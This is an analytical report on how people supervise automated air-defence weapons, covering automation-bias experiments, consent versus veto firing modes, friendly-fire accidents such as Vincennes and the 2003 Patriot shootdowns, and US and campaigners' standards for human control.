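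Automation does not always reduce awareness. Olson also cites studies of instrument landings in which pilots detected failures better with the autopilot on, as long as it reduced their workload without hiding what the aircraft was doing. Software that links radar returns could likewise free an operator to notice that a medical helicopter is due. The risk of reduced awareness is greater when the software also interprets the returns and displays only the result.

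### Friend or foe, with advice

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested how well about 9,000 adults in nine countries could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones with advice from either a person or an AI system. The earlier experiments with pilots and simulated aircraft were small and did not test this task. Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave operators in the group most prone to over-reliance.

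*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers, with the general public. The West Point participants understood AI's abilities more accurately and were less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Cummings and Mitchell had recruited some military personnel two decades earlier, but far too few to compare them with civilians.

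This is the best recent evidence that crews may do better than the older literature suggests, and the paper concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. However, the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from training, because West Point selects its entrants, and they differ from the public in age and education. Results from an officer academy also may not apply to battery crews.

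The paper adds that military AI carries risks unrelated to an individual operator's bias, since senior commanders may adopt a flawed system or use it badly. If a headquarters gives one person several squadrons of interceptors to supervise, even an operator who trusts the system only as much as its reliability warrants cannot correct that decision from the console. The paper proposes experiments with teams, which would be closer to how an air-defence battery works.

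### What helps, and how much

The evidence is strongest for limiting the number of targets per operator. In the four-aircraft experiment, extra work worsened nearly every measure, whatever help the software gave. Cummings and Mitchell describe two overloaded participants. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to control all four, missed six targets and took nearly five minutes to notice that one aircraft was circling. Mitchell and colleagues infer that there must be a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

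How many aircraft one person can supervise depends on the task. Supervising four aircraft on long missions is a different workload from following four tracks on a radar screen, and one operator may manage 15 drones that fly in formation but not five that cross an airliner's route. Anduril's claim that one person can supervise several squadrons of Roadrunners needs to be tested by measuring how many of the system's errors that person catches, as well as how many drones the system hits.

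The case for showing uncertainty is more indirect. The recommendation group's software highlighted periods when it expected the operator to be too busy. Its forecasts were reliable for the next five minutes and much less so for 10 or 15 minutes ahead, but the display shaded them all alike. In the quiet session, participants allowed for the difference. Under pressure, they treated every forecast as equally likely, repeatedly asked for schedule changes and scored worst of the four groups. This is evidence that hiding uncertainty can do harm. Cummings and Mitchell did not test a display that showed uncertainty, so how much it would help is unknown.

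For air defence, a confidence score is probably less useful than a list of the evidence behind it. "Hostile, 94 per cent" gives the operator nothing to check, but if the label shows that the track has no transponder reply and no camera picture, and that its route matches a friendly corridor, the operator knows where to look. Layout also matters. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

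That result also counts against the simplest forced checks. If software makes an operator open the camera view before the "approve" button works, the operator may still miss what is in the picture. Checks also take time. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a report for the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which people planned routes with an imperfect aid. They took longer when the automation was high because they were verifying its suggestions. A stricter check would require operators to identify the object themselves before the software displayed its label. They would then have to look at the evidence, though the argument for this rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

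Operators who supervise several interceptors also have to switch between cameras, and they lose their bearings with each switch. Ruff and Calhoun tested a display that zooms out from one aircraft's view to a wide view of the area, then zooms in on the next. It improved people's decisions about where to point the new camera. The fully automatic version took about seven and a half seconds, which is fast enough for a propeller drone but too slow for a cruise missile if the operator has only six seconds for the whole decision.

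Training with planted errors gives operators practice at catching mistakes they rarely see on duty. If software mislabels one track in a thousand, an operator may finish a deployment without seeing a mistake, and will have learned that checking is pointless. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A battery would have to plant errors in a simulator or with its weapons disconnected, since a false track on a live system could set off a real launch. The pilots who missed what they did not expect are a good reason to try this method, as is the West Point paper's conclusion about training. Neither shows how long the benefit lasts, or whether crews who check carefully in a drill still do so during routine duty.

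Giving operators something to do may help them stay vigilant. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) cites a 2007 experiment in which people watched for threats to an uncrewed aircraft. The usual decline in attention disappeared when they could click the mouse to destroy a threat they had spotted. This favours asking operators for consent over giving them a veto, which leaves them idle while things go well. But the participants were watching for things to shoot. Noticing the one track that should be left alone is a different task, and someone keen to fire may be worse at it.

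Mixing levels of automation can also slow people down and confuse them. In another experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people first assigned jobs to several aircraft and then replanned their routes. They finished faster when both tasks had a similar level of automation. A follow-up with a heavier workload found further signs that people confused the settings and acted as though a different one were on. A battery that waits for approval on slow targets but fires at fast ones unless someone stops it could therefore perform worse than its design suggests.

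### Students, pilots and tired crews

Air-defence officers can fairly object that students at a screen are not a trained crew, which practises together, knows the local air traffic and will answer for a mistake. The West Point result supports the objection, but the cockpit experiments weaken it, because Olson and Sarter's participants flew the Boeing 757 and still approved faulty actions. Trained Patriot crews also shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

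Laboratory studies may even overstate how well people catch errors. Each of those pilots met a conflict in all eight descents, so after the first few they had good reason to look for another. In service, an operator may wait months for an error. The sessions with simulated aircraft also lasted only half an hour, a small fraction of a night shift.

The participants in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator experiment were also in no danger. They were paid $10 an hour, with a $50 prize for the best score. According to Olson's review, people under time pressure use less information, give more weight to whatever seems most important and stick to one strategy. Fear of an incoming missile probably has similar effects, although nobody can ethically test that in a laboratory. Tiredness and fear may also lead to different mistakes. An exhausted operator is more likely to do nothing, which prevents a wrong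 shot only if the system needs consent to fire. A frightened operator may approve everything, in which case requiring consent offers no protection.

### Is approval safer?

The experiments do not show whether people catch more errors under consent or under a veto. The early advantage for consent did not reappear in the follow-up study, and the four-aircraft experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large difference. There is still reason to expect fewer wrong shots under consent, because the system does not fire on tracks that nobody has time to check, including hostile ones, as in the earlier example of 20 drones.

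Take the innocent aircraft that the software has labelled hostile. Let u be the share that the operator never gets to, and d the share of errors that the operator catches among those checked. The weapon then attacks this share of them:

Consent: (1 − u) × (1 − d)

Veto: u + (1 − u) × (1 − d)

The difference between the modes is exactly u. The table uses illustrative values.

| Operator | Never reached (u) | Errors caught (d) | Wrongly attacked under consent | Wrongly attacked under veto |
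|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has time and checks well | 0% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Overloaded | 40% | 60% | 24% | 64% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The formula assumes that an operator catches the same share of errors in both modes, but this hardly matters for the overloaded operator. Under a veto, even an overloaded operator who caught every error among the tracks checked would let the weapon attack 40 per cent of the innocent aircraft, compared with 24 per cent for the less careful operator under consent.

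Requiring consent is therefore safer for friendly and civilian aircraft when the operator is overloaded, absent or unsure, as long as the operator is willing to leave some requests unanswered. Few people will find that easy during a raid, when drones are getting through. If a crew habitually approves every request, consent protects these aircraft no better than a veto that nobody uses, although the log will still show a human decision for every shot. An armed force can test for this habit by mislabelling some friendly aircraft as hostile in an exercise, at the pace of a real raid, and counting how many the crew refuses to attack.

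## Patriot, Aegis and other supervised air defences: their modes and accidents

For more than 40 years, navies and armies have used air defences that fire unless somebody stops them, so evidence about how people supervise such weapons comes from combat as well as simulators. Most of the public evidence concerns accidents. In some, nobody stopped an automatic shot, and in others a person approved a mistaken one.

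### Automatic fire since the 1980s

During the Second World War, gunners on US warships tracked enemy aircraft by hand, although a new gunsight calculated how far ahead to aim. Faster aircraft and missiles later left gunners less time to do this. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, describes how the loss of an Israeli destroyer to low-flying missiles in 1967 worried navies. The US Navy responded with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980. By 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over 20 countries.

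The US Army briefly operated Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles, in the 1970s. Once its crew gave permission to start, the computer did most of the fighting. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that an engineer working on Patriot later said the system's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard. John Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years.

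Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where there are no airliners. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and civilian traffic, and Hawley's early studies suggested that its software couldn't handle ambiguous cases there. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to stop Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception.

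### Who selects the target and who can stop the shot

Phalanx protects a single ship or base at very short range. In automatic mode, its radar searches for fast objects on a threatening course, and the computer selects targets and fires at them unless a sailor intervenes. The gun is effective to about 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. The crew therefore makes its main decision before any target appears, when it switches on automatic mode.

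Countries may use the Phalanx gun differently. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a human has to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. In his answer, which Bode and Watts quote, he did not say whether switching the gun to automatic counts as authorisation.

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, connects a radar to computers and long-range missiles. A person can approve each shot. Officers can also write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, for how the system treats tracks with a certain speed, height or course. If a rule permits automatic fire, the software picks individual targets of the type the officers chose. A rule limited to very fast objects just above the waves leaves most decisions with the crew, while a broader rule leaves them fewer.

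Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main objection to the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing and gives the crew few chances to influence what the software does. Bode and Watts quote a description in which a person still makes the final launch decision in automatic mode. One of the 2003 accidents contradicts this, because a launcher fired without a separate order.

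| System in automatic mode | Who selects the target | How a person can stop it | When crews use the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | the gun's computer | hold fire or leave automatic mode | when fast missiles or rockets may arrive |
| Aegis | software, under rules that officers set | block firing or change the rules | when an attack may be too fast for the crew |
| Patriot | software, from the track's behaviour | halt the engagement or abort the missile | mainly against ballistic missiles |

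Bode and Watts collected reaction times in their *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021). Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's longer-range S-400 takes nine or ten seconds. Some of these figures may be sales claims. The figures also describe how fast the machine can act, so a crew may have longer.

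### What newer systems change

Phalanx fires only at objects that are close and approaching. An interceptor such as Roadrunner-M flies out to meet its target, so a mistake can happen over a much larger area. A weapon with ten times the range covers a hundred times the area, which may include an air corridor or a neighbouring unit's airspace.

Loitering interceptors add a problem of timing. A crew can switch Phalanx back to manual once an attack is over, but if a crew authorises a circling interceptor to attack anything in an area, a friendly helicopter may enter before the permission expires. Being able to return helps only if somebody remembers to recall the interceptor or the software sets a time limit.

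One person may also have to supervise more weapons. A Patriot control station has two operators, who work from a shared radar picture. Anduril proposes one operator for several squadrons of Roadrunners.

Many newer systems also use classifiers that learn from examples, particularly to recognise objects in camera images. In 2003 Patriot relied on written criteria such as an object's flight profile and point of origin, so investigators could read them after an accident and find one that was too broad. A learned classifier may separate drones from birds far better than a written rule, but its makers cannot trace a mistake to a single line. They have to test it on many examples, and again after retraining.

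The accidents below are therefore better evidence about crews, training and communications than about the newest recognition software.

### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, but its captain, Will Rogers, approved the shot himself.

An earlier failure to fire helps explain the decision to shoot down the airliner. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's crew had been watching the jet, but the captain chose not to engage it, and the ship's Phalanx was on standby. US commanders then loosened the rules of engagement. After the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, told Congress that captains who genuinely believed they were under threat were expected to "act aggressively".

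Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military aircraft. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent warnings on civilian and military channels and took the silence as a further sign of hostility, although the pilot was probably not listening to those channels. According to Bode and Watts, the decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

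The captain heard that the aircraft was descending, but the Pentagon's investigation later established that Aegis had shown it climbing. The investigation concluded that the system had "performed as designed". Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, so the crew had to make that judgement.

A change of track number may explain the false report. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then automatically replaced it with 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using. The old number went to a US Navy A-6 that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Captain Rogers did not know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have found the descending A-6 instead of the airliner. The altitude data were correct, but the crew needed the new number to find the airliner's altitude.

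The Sides received the same radar data over a link but did not have Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. His crew recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. This is strong evidence that a crew could have read the situation correctly, but weaker evidence that Aegis caused the error, because the ships had different captains and the Vincennes was in the middle of a gun battle.

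The investigators thought combat stress had probably played a significant part and recommended studying it. A seven-year research project followed, and the Navy redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. Bode and Watts note that specialists still doubt whether even a very well-trained crew could cope with so much data under stress.

### Patriot and the British Tornado

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army had become confident enough in Patriot's automatic mode to reduce its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about this in 1992, in conversations and an unpublished paper, but says he "got nowhere".

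On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and could have been attacking the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. A 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision, according to a book by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre that Bode and Watts cite.

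The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too general. They covered the many types available worldwide, although the crew only needed to worry about those Iraq might have. Broader criteria match more real missiles, but also more friendly jets. Bode and Watts describe this as a fault in the algorithm's training data, but the inquiry's wording suggests a badly chosen rule.

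The inquiry also listed the battery's identification procedures, its firing doctrine and training, the fact that it was operating on its own, and the reliability of the Tornado's transponder. It said Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

The battery's mode is not entirely clear. Bode and Watts say that US forces used Patriot in automatic mode in this war, but according to the inquiry the crew launched the missile, which sounds as if they had to consent to the launch. In either mode, a minute would have been long enough for the 15-second check in the earlier examples. The crew did make a check, but the missing reply did not show what the target was, so they needed a second source of information more than they needed extra time.

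On 25 March a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot's instruments warned him, and he fired at the battery.

### Patriot and the American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they put the launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode. The software could still decide to attack, but no missile would launch until somebody made a launcher ready. In practice, a launch now needed a person's approval, rather than going ahead unless someone vetoed it.

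On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for an attack. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

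The order had two meanings, and the director either did not know the second or forgot it under pressure. The person whose action released the missile had not decided to attack anything. An outside observer could describe the system as on the loop because of its software setting, or in the loop because of the standby launchers. Either description would leave out the danger that a routine preparation also gave permission to fire.

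An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after launch, and recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the American reviews found

In its 2005 report on Patriot, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that many training exercises had already revealed the problem. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but most of the aircraft over Iraq in 2003 were friendly.

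Hawley led a separate review for the Army. Major General Michael Vane had asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, prepared its operators badly and failed to accept that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating one.

The Army then required Patriot crews to get authorisation from the Air Force before engaging. This protected friendly aircraft but made it more likely that enemy missiles would get through. Hawley says the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask. Training became slightly longer but was otherwise much the same.

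### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 battery fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defences were on their highest alert for retaliation. Iran had not closed its airspace to civilian flights.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace commander, said the operator had mistaken the Boeing 737 for a cruise missile after several warnings that such missiles were coming. The operator had about ten seconds to decide. According to Iranian accounts, he tried to get authorisation, but jamming or heavy network traffic prevented it.

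Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign it with north. The screen therefore showed the airliner more than 100 degrees from its true direction. The operator received no answer from his headquarters and fired without the required approval.

Experts whom Bode and Watts cite said the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have shown it was civilian. The misaligned radar weakens this early criticism, because the operator could not reliably match the track to a corridor. Speed and altitude should still have raised doubts, since the airliner had just taken off and was climbing.

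Tor can also fire automatically, and early reports did not establish which mode the crew was using. Bode and Watts think it was probably manual, because an airliner behaves too differently from a cruise missile to fit the software's criteria. The later Iranian account, in which the operator reported the target and waited for an answer, supports this. If that account is accurate, the crew broke a sound rule. It required the operator to hold fire if nobody answered, even though he believed a missile was on its way.

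### Gettysburg and the returning jets

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from the carrier in its own group, USS Harry S. Truman, and shot one down. Both crew members survived. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the jets were returning to the carrier, and Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles* reports that the ship's crew had mistaken them for cruise missiles. Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser, like Vincennes, and in both cases the captain decided to fire.

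In its investigation, published a year later, the Navy concluded that the captain's decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. This verdict on the captain is harsher than the one on the Patriot crews, whom Hawley defended for following their training.

But the investigation did not blame the captain alone. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed. AP adds that regular missile attacks put the carrier's crew under stress during the same deployment. The case is troubling because a cruiser's crew should know more about jets from their own carrier than about almost any other aircraft. It also shows that requiring the captain's consent does not make up for poor information about friendly aircraft.

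The Navy said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions" but did not specify them in its announcement. In its release, which Seawaves reprinted, the Navy presents the findings as a reason to keep investing in people.

### The F-15s over Kuwait

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. US Central Command said the same day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, CENTCOM, 2026). All six crew members survived.

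The phrase suggests ground-launched missiles, but the command did not say so. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* calls that explanation plausible, partly because all the crews survived. Janes reports that Iranian pilots claimed their low-level raid confused the Kuwaitis into firing, but the pilots had an obvious reason to take the credit.

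Central Command said the cause was under investigation, and neither government appears to have published a result. If a fighter pilot fired, the incident would still be friendly fire in a crowded sky, but it would not be evidence about automatic ground-based defences or the Roadrunners that Washington later approved for sale to Kuwait.

### Comparing the accidents

| Accident | Mode | First known error | Could a person have stopped it? | What changed afterwards |
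|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | consent | the crew took an airliner for a fighter | yes, the captain could have held fire | the Navy redesigned parts of the displays |
| British Tornado, 2003 | unclear, apparently consent | the software labelled a jet as a missile | yes, within about a minute | commanders put launchers on standby |
| US F/A-18, 2003 | automatic, with launchers on standby | interference created a false missile track | yes, by keeping launchers on standby or aborting the missile | crews needed Air Force authorisation |
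| Flight 752, 2020 | unclear, probably consent | the crew did not realign the radar | yes, by waiting for authorisation | unclear |
| US F/A-18, 2024 | consent | the crew took returning jets for cruise missiles | yes, the captain could have held fire | unspecified action against those responsible |
| US F-15Es, 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | no published findings |

In each of the first five cases, someone could have prevented the shot but didn't, because they believed something false about the target or, in the Patriot director's case, about the weapon.

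Time pressure only partly explains these accidents. Rogers had about four minutes to decide, and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had about one. Bode and Watts quote the French company Thales as saying that an infrared camera on its Crotale system can show whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. In daylight, with four minutes available, pictures from an interceptor like Roadrunner-M could have shown the Vincennes crew that Flight 655 was an airliner.

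Communications failed in different ways. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was working alone, and the Iranian operator could not reach his headquarters. Bode and Watts's study also covers Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently operating without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it. Vincennes, by contrast, was well connected, but its link with another ship caused the confusing change of track number.

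### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have left operators with tasks that are both minimal and "impossibly complex". Operators do little while the system works, but must suddenly understand and correct it when it fails. Bode and Watts call this control "meaningless" because operators lack the time and information to deliberate about a particular target, and because each software upgrade has reduced their role a little further.

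Bode and Watts also claim that these systems have created a norm, a shared sense of what is acceptable. Governments debate future autonomous weapons while treating existing air defences as unproblematic. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. Bode and Watts fear that if a six-second veto counts as control in air defence, it will count elsewhere. In their view, an operator must understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation and be able to question the system's choice.

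Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force. Hawley says that in practice little more than "a warm body" at the console can satisfy this requirement. He also describes how the Army gradually moved from discouraging Patriot's automatic mode to relying on it, without preparing its crews for the difference.

The broader claim is less certain. Bode and Watts drew on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and acknowledge that rules of engagement are mostly secret. A system that can fire automatically may spend nearly all its time in manual mode. They also studied crews in detail only where something had gone wrong. Bode and Watts believe these crews are typical, and they may be, but a study of failures cannot establish that.

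Several of the accidents also don't fit their argument well. The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg approved their ships' shots, and an Iranian operator apparently fired against procedure. Automation may still have shaped what these people saw, as the changed track number did. But poor training, fear and bad communications can also cause a wrongful shot from a weapon with very little automation.

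Defenders of automatic fire reply that it saves lives. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system less effective, and gives ship self-defence as an example. The attack on the Stark shows the danger of not firing. US officials told CNN that the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx in January 2024 to destroy a Houthi missile about a mile away, but they did not say which mode the gun was in.

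Claims about lives saved also need checking. The US Army said that Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts cite a congressional inquiry that put the share at less than 9 per cent. Part of the difference came from counting a success whenever a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, even if the Scud survived.

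The reply shows that removing automatic fire would leave ships more exposed, but it does not refute Bode and Watts, because a gun can save a ship even if its supervisor contributes nothing. When a ship has five seconds left, a useful supervisor is probably one who switched the gun on at the right moment and will switch it off when friendly aircraft return. Bode and Watts put more weight on control at the moment of attack, when that supervisor can do very little.

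### Why there is no error rate

Patriot made 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of them (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft, a rate the US Army called unacceptable. This estimate is very rough because there were so few engagements. If each had the same independent chance of destroying a friendly aircraft, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

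The percentage also depends on how often the enemy attacked. If Iraq had fired more missiles and Patriot had correctly engaged 98 instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been 2 per cent of its shots. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to roughly one in 20,000. Neither figure measures how well the operators supervised the system.

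That would require knowing how many friendly or civilian aircraft the software wrongly labelled as hostile, and how many of those errors the crews caught. If the software made 100 such errors and the crews caught 98, two aircraft would be lost. If it made only two errors and the crews caught neither, the public record would show the same two losses.

The modes are also hard to compare. More of the accidents in the table seem to have happened under consent than under a veto, but crews may also spend far more hours in modes that require approval. Without those hours, or a count of the targets in each mode, nobody can say which has the higher rate of wrongful shots. The cases missing from the table probably also differ from those in it, because a destroyed airliner always becomes public but a missile fired at a false track in an empty sky may not. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls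 with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war but gives no total.

Much of the necessary information could come from the weapons' own recordings. Investigators knew that Flight 655 was climbing because Vincennes had recorded the data. If armed forces reviewed recordings from ordinary duty as well as from accidents, they could count the false labels, the shots that operators stopped and the hostile targets that got through while a crew was still checking.

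## "Appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control": the rules

No treaty in force specifies how much a person must know or do before an air-defence weapon fires. The debate is mostly about two phrases. The United States requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many campaigners and some governments want "meaningful human control". The American standard lets a weapon choose and attack targets by itself if that suits the situation. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, though its supporters disagree about how strict it should be.

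### What the two standards ask for

The phrase "appropriate human judgment" comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. It applies to "commanders and operators", so the judgement does not have to come from the person at the console. A commander who decides in advance that a battery may fire automatically at fast, low objects after dark has exercised judgement over the use of force, even if the operator on duty that night approves none of the shots.

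The Directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called this vagueness deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a sailor with five seconds left cannot exercise as much judgement as a crew with four minutes. But the vagueness also makes a breach hard to prove, because the armed force decides for itself what was appropriate.

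The Directive allows for some mistakes. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. This is the familiar trade-off between letting threats through and firing at the wrong targets. The Directive sets no acceptable level, but leaves the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

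Article 36, a British campaign group, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Most versions require a person to understand the weapon and the situation and to have real influence over each attack. Just Security considers the phrase as ambiguous as the American one. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions:

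- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** its actions trace back to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

The "system" here includes the crew and its procedures as well as the machine. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. By this account, an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on may have no meaningful control, while a commander who set narrow limits hours earlier may have it.

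### Air defence against the two conditions

A simple way to test for tracking is to change one fact that should matter and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose a Phalanx gun faces a missile, and then a friendly jet on the same course at the same speed. The gun measures course and speed, so it would probably fire at both. On open water, with friendly aircraft kept away, those measurements are good evidence of an attack, but they are much weaker evidence beside an airport. Whether the gun meets the tracking condition can therefore depend on where it is used.

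Human supervisors can act on information the sensors lack, such as by suspending firing because a medical helicopter is due. They can also introduce errors. Aboard the Vincennes in 1988, Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude, but the captain based his decision on a false report.

Tracing depends on what people knew. In 2003 the Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" did not realise that this would release a missile, so the shot does not trace to the director. It may trace to the commanders who had put the launchers on standby and left the software in automatic mode, but only if they understood what a readiness order would do.

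Knowledge can also be split between people. An engineer may know how a classifier behaves but not tonight's flight plan, while the lieutenant on duty knows the flight plan but not the classifier's training data. On a strict reading, tracing fails if nobody understands enough of both, even if everyone has done their job. The table applies the two conditions to several cases.

| Case | Does it respond to the relevant reasons? | Does it trace to someone who understands it? |
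|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on open water during a missile attack | mostly | yes, if the officer who switched it on knows how it selects targets |
| Vincennes, 1988 | no, the captain acted on a false report | probably, to the captain |
| Patriot and the British Tornado, 2003 | no, a friendly jet fitted the criteria for a missile | doubtful, because crews had learned to trust the software |
| Patriot and the US F/A-18, 2003 | no, interference looked like a missile | not to the director, perhaps to the commanders |
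| One operator with several squadrons of Roadrunners | depends on how many targets the operator can check | depends on training and on who chose the settings |

The account's main weakness is that both conditions are matters of degree and neither has a minimum standard. Every sensor misses something relevant, and no commander understands all of the software. After an accident, the conditions help to locate where control broke down, but to certify a new weapon, an inspector would also need measurements, such as the share of planted errors that crews catch.

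### What the Directive requires

The Directive sets requirements for both the weapon and the people who use it:

- **Testing.** The armed services must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. After later software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work.
- **Time and area.** The weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area that its commanders and operators intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask for further input.
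- **Termination.** Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Supervised weapons must also let them end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- **Training.** The services must certify that operators know what the system can do and have learned to exercise appropriate judgement.

It also requires that each weapon undergo a legal review and that the relevant staff be able to audit the technology. It sets no minimum decision time and no maximum number of targets per operator. A weapon that gives its supervisor six seconds to decide could pass if officials judged that appropriate.

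An autonomous weapon also needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The research chief joins them for the first decision and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The deputy secretary of defence may waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". The Directive provides no similar waiver for its separate testing rules.

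It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that none had needed to. When campaigners asked in January 2023, officials would not discuss specific weapons. Michael Horowitz, who was then responsible for the policy and had co-written the nine-country study of automation bias, said that the Directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not cover early research and experiments. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, concluded that it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

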